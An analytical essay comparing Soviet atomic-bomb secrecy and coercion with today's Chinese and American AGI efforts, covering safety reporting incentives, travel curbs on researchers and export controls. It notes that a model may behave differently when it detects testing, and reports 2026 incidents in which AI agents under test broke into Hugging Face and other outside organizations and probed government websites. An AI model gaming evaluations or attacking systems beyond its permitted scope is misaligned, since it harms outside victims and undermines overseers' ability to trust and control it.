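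Stalin's government spent a much larger share of its economy on the bomb than the Americans did, but China has not yet done the equivalent for frontier AI. Although an authoritarian government may be able to demand great sacrifices for a project, American investors have so far put in more money. According to Enikos, state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion.

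### A goal without a test

Beria could not judge physics, but he could see whether a bomb exploded, and no such test exists for AGI. According to Zilan Qian, many American researchers expect AGI to come from software that writes better software, while many Chinese scientists believe a machine also has to learn by acting in the physical world. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same system was AGI, whereas forecasters of the Soviet bomb, though often vague about their goal, knew what a bomb was.

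Parts of AI research have clear tests, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical proof is valid. A coercive project might do well on this kind of work, as Soviet weapons designers did. Safety is much harder to test, because a model can behave well in every trial and still fail in a situation that nobody tried. It might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

This changes how fear affects people who notice problems. Suppose a researcher suspects a flaw. Reporting it brings a personal harm R, such as a manager's anger. If the researcher stays silent, there is a chance q that the flaw comes to light anyway and brings a punishment P. A frightened, self-interested researcher reports the flaw only if q × P is greater than R. The numbers below are invented.

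| | Flaw in a bomb part | Hidden flaw in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it comes to light anyway (q) | 90% | 5% |
| Punishment for having stayed silent (P) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of silence (q × P) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of reporting (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Safer choice for the researcher | Report it | Stay silent |

Fear of punishment helps in the first case because the bomb will soon expose the flaw. In the second case, the ruler would have to raise the punishment above 20 to get the same honesty. But harsher punishment usually makes reporting more dangerous too, since the manager who receives the bad news is also afraid. It is better to lower R, for example by letting researchers report to someone whose career does not depend on the project.

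The Soviet record suggests that R depends on what the report implies, since Kurchatov could admit delays but Kapitsa could not criticize Beria. A warning that a system is unsafe and that work must stop is more like Kapitsa's letter than Kurchatov's admissions of delay, because it means telling the ruler that the project itself is a mistake.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has said it wants to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ministry may well be sincere, but it can act only on problems that laboratories report or its own inspectors find.

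Companies in liberal countries have a milder form of the same problem. An engineer whose shares would lose value if a release were delayed also has a reason to keep quiet. But the engineer can usually resign, go to a newspaper or join a competitor without risking prison, so a warning can get out in more ways.

### Captive specialists and automated ones

The clearest sign of coercion in Chinese AI is the control of travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the authorities decide whom to restrict by importance to the country as well as rank. Such limits had long applied to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies but were unusual in private business.

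In September the government extended the rule to the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits cover. Separate rules, which the government announced publicly, took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people the government considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security.

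These researchers are still much freer than Soviet bomb scientists were. They can change employers, and Tech Times reports that DeepSeek sought outside money partly to offer shares to staff whom rivals were trying to hire. Luo Fuli had already left DeepSeek to lead the model team at Xiaomi, an electronics company. For five years the United States also barred a specialist, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, from leaving the country. But he was one man, whom it had accused of being a communist, while China is applying the rule to people it trusts and wants to keep.

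Travel limits can keep people in the country, but they give those abroad a reason not to return. China's weapons programme relied on scientists who had come home by choice. Some researchers still return, such as Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent and wants to build a lasting AGI organization there, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. But most stay abroad. Zilan Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. Low pay and scarce chips would be enough to explain why most stay, and the travel limits are too recent to have affected her figures.

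AI may eventually reduce the need for human specialists. MiniMax, a Chinese company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, says one of its systems found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither claim has much independent support, and most of the designs may be of little use.

If such systems improve, a ruler might no longer have to grant scientists any autonomy, because software could replace people who might resign, ask for a country house or write letters about bad management. Physicists under Stalin and Mao were safest while the state needed them, and a researcher whom AI could replace would lose that protection.

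Automation would probably remove the need for many obedient specialists before it removed the need for a few independent ones, because somebody would still have to decide what the automated researchers should work on and whether their results were right. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law received technical reports that he could not understand, and a ruler might not understand an AI system's output either. He could have a second AI system check the first, but systems trained in similar ways can share a fault. For some years, at least, the few people who understood both systems would become more important, and the project would depend heavily on whether they felt safe enough to disagree with the ruler.

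### Who reports an accident

American AI companies had several accidents in 2026 that help compare incentives to disclose. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its own findings the same day.

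Other disclosures took longer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. The companies may have been slow to notice these incidents, to report them, or both.

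These delays are short compared with the decades both governments took to disclose releases from their plutonium plants. Those plants were secret, whereas Hugging Face was a separate company that could announce the attack without asking OpenAI. Disclosure may depend more on a victim who is free to speak than on an honest laboratory, and in both America and China, an accident that stays inside one company's computers has no such victim.

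We can't fairly count Chinese AI incidents, because a low number could mean either good safety or concealment. But Chinese AI is less secret than the Soviet bomb programme was in one way, because foreigners can download many of the best Chinese models and look for faults themselves. They can't do this with most leading American models.

The government may now restrict this. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (weights) or ranked among the world's top ten. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries consult. Colville says the draft would also ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities. Weights that are already public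 are exempt, and the ministries have promised automatic licences for some open-source exports.

The proposal is milder than the American Restricted Data rules of 1946. It has a reasonable safety purpose, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Its effect on outside scrutiny will depend on how freely officials grant licences. If companies stop publishing their best models, foreigners will know much less about faults in Chinese AI.

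### Evidence that control and innovation can go together

Some research on China contradicts the idea that political control must harm AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched data on local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. They found that officials bought more of this technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped to prevent later protests. The contracts also helped the firms that won them to develop more new software, for private customers as well as for the government, and these firms were also more likely to export.

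This study is stronger evidence than a comparison of two bomb programmes because it covers many firms and places. But the state bought from the firms and supplied them with data, and the study does not show that threatening engineers made them more productive. Facial recognition also has a fairly clear test, since people can check whether the system identified the right person. The result therefore fits the Soviet pattern of succeeding when goals were definite, and it may not extend to research whose faults are hard to see.

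Another objection is that a liberal country might develop the same faults if it put its AI work into one national project. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. That project withheld safety warnings from Oak Ridge's staff and from families near its first test. A single AI project would also leave researchers with only one possible employer, the situation China's purged physicists faced.

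The objection is convincing on secrecy and on the loss of rival employers. It is weaker on punishment, because courts and an elected Congress would still exist, though they often took decades to help the victims of radiation. How a project is organised can matter as much as the type of government. Staff at several competing Chinese companies might voice more internal criticism than staff at one secret American laboratory.

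### Ord's and Gordin's cautions

Ord advises readers to treat the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of "a nearby land", not as a map. He wrote in 2022 that the new technologies were not weapons, that the world was not on the brink of total war, and that companies might compete in place of national programmes. He was right about the companies, but his distinction between AI and weapons has become less clear now that AI agents have broken into real organizations during tests.

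Gordin points out that American forecasters had an easier task in 1945 than AGI forecasters have today. They were watching one rival and one technology, which the United States had already built, and most still misjudged when the rival would build it. Different people held different secrets then, as they do now, but today companies keep many of them.

Forecasters can also have interests to defend, as the American air force and navy did in the 1940s. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over autocracies allows. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A company that sells AI has a financial interest in the answer, and so does a Chinese laboratory that wants more state money.

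The bomb is only one precedent, and the findings about it are too uncertain for us to estimate how many months an authoritarian AGI project would gain or lose. They are more useful for deciding what to look for.

### Questions for assessing such a project

- Has the state given one body first call on chips and researchers, or do companies still compete for them?
- Is the project reproducing results from elsewhere, and how has it done on problems that nobody else has solved?
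- Which result will the ruler accept as success, and did the people who will be judged by the test also choose it?
- Can a researcher report a safety problem to somebody outside the project, and has such a report ever delayed a release?
- Can researchers refuse a task, change employers and travel, and what happened to the last well-known person who tried?
- If AI does much of the research, who is able to check its results, and can they safely say that it is wrong?
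- How long after an accident did the public learn of it, and did the news come from the laboratory or from a victim?
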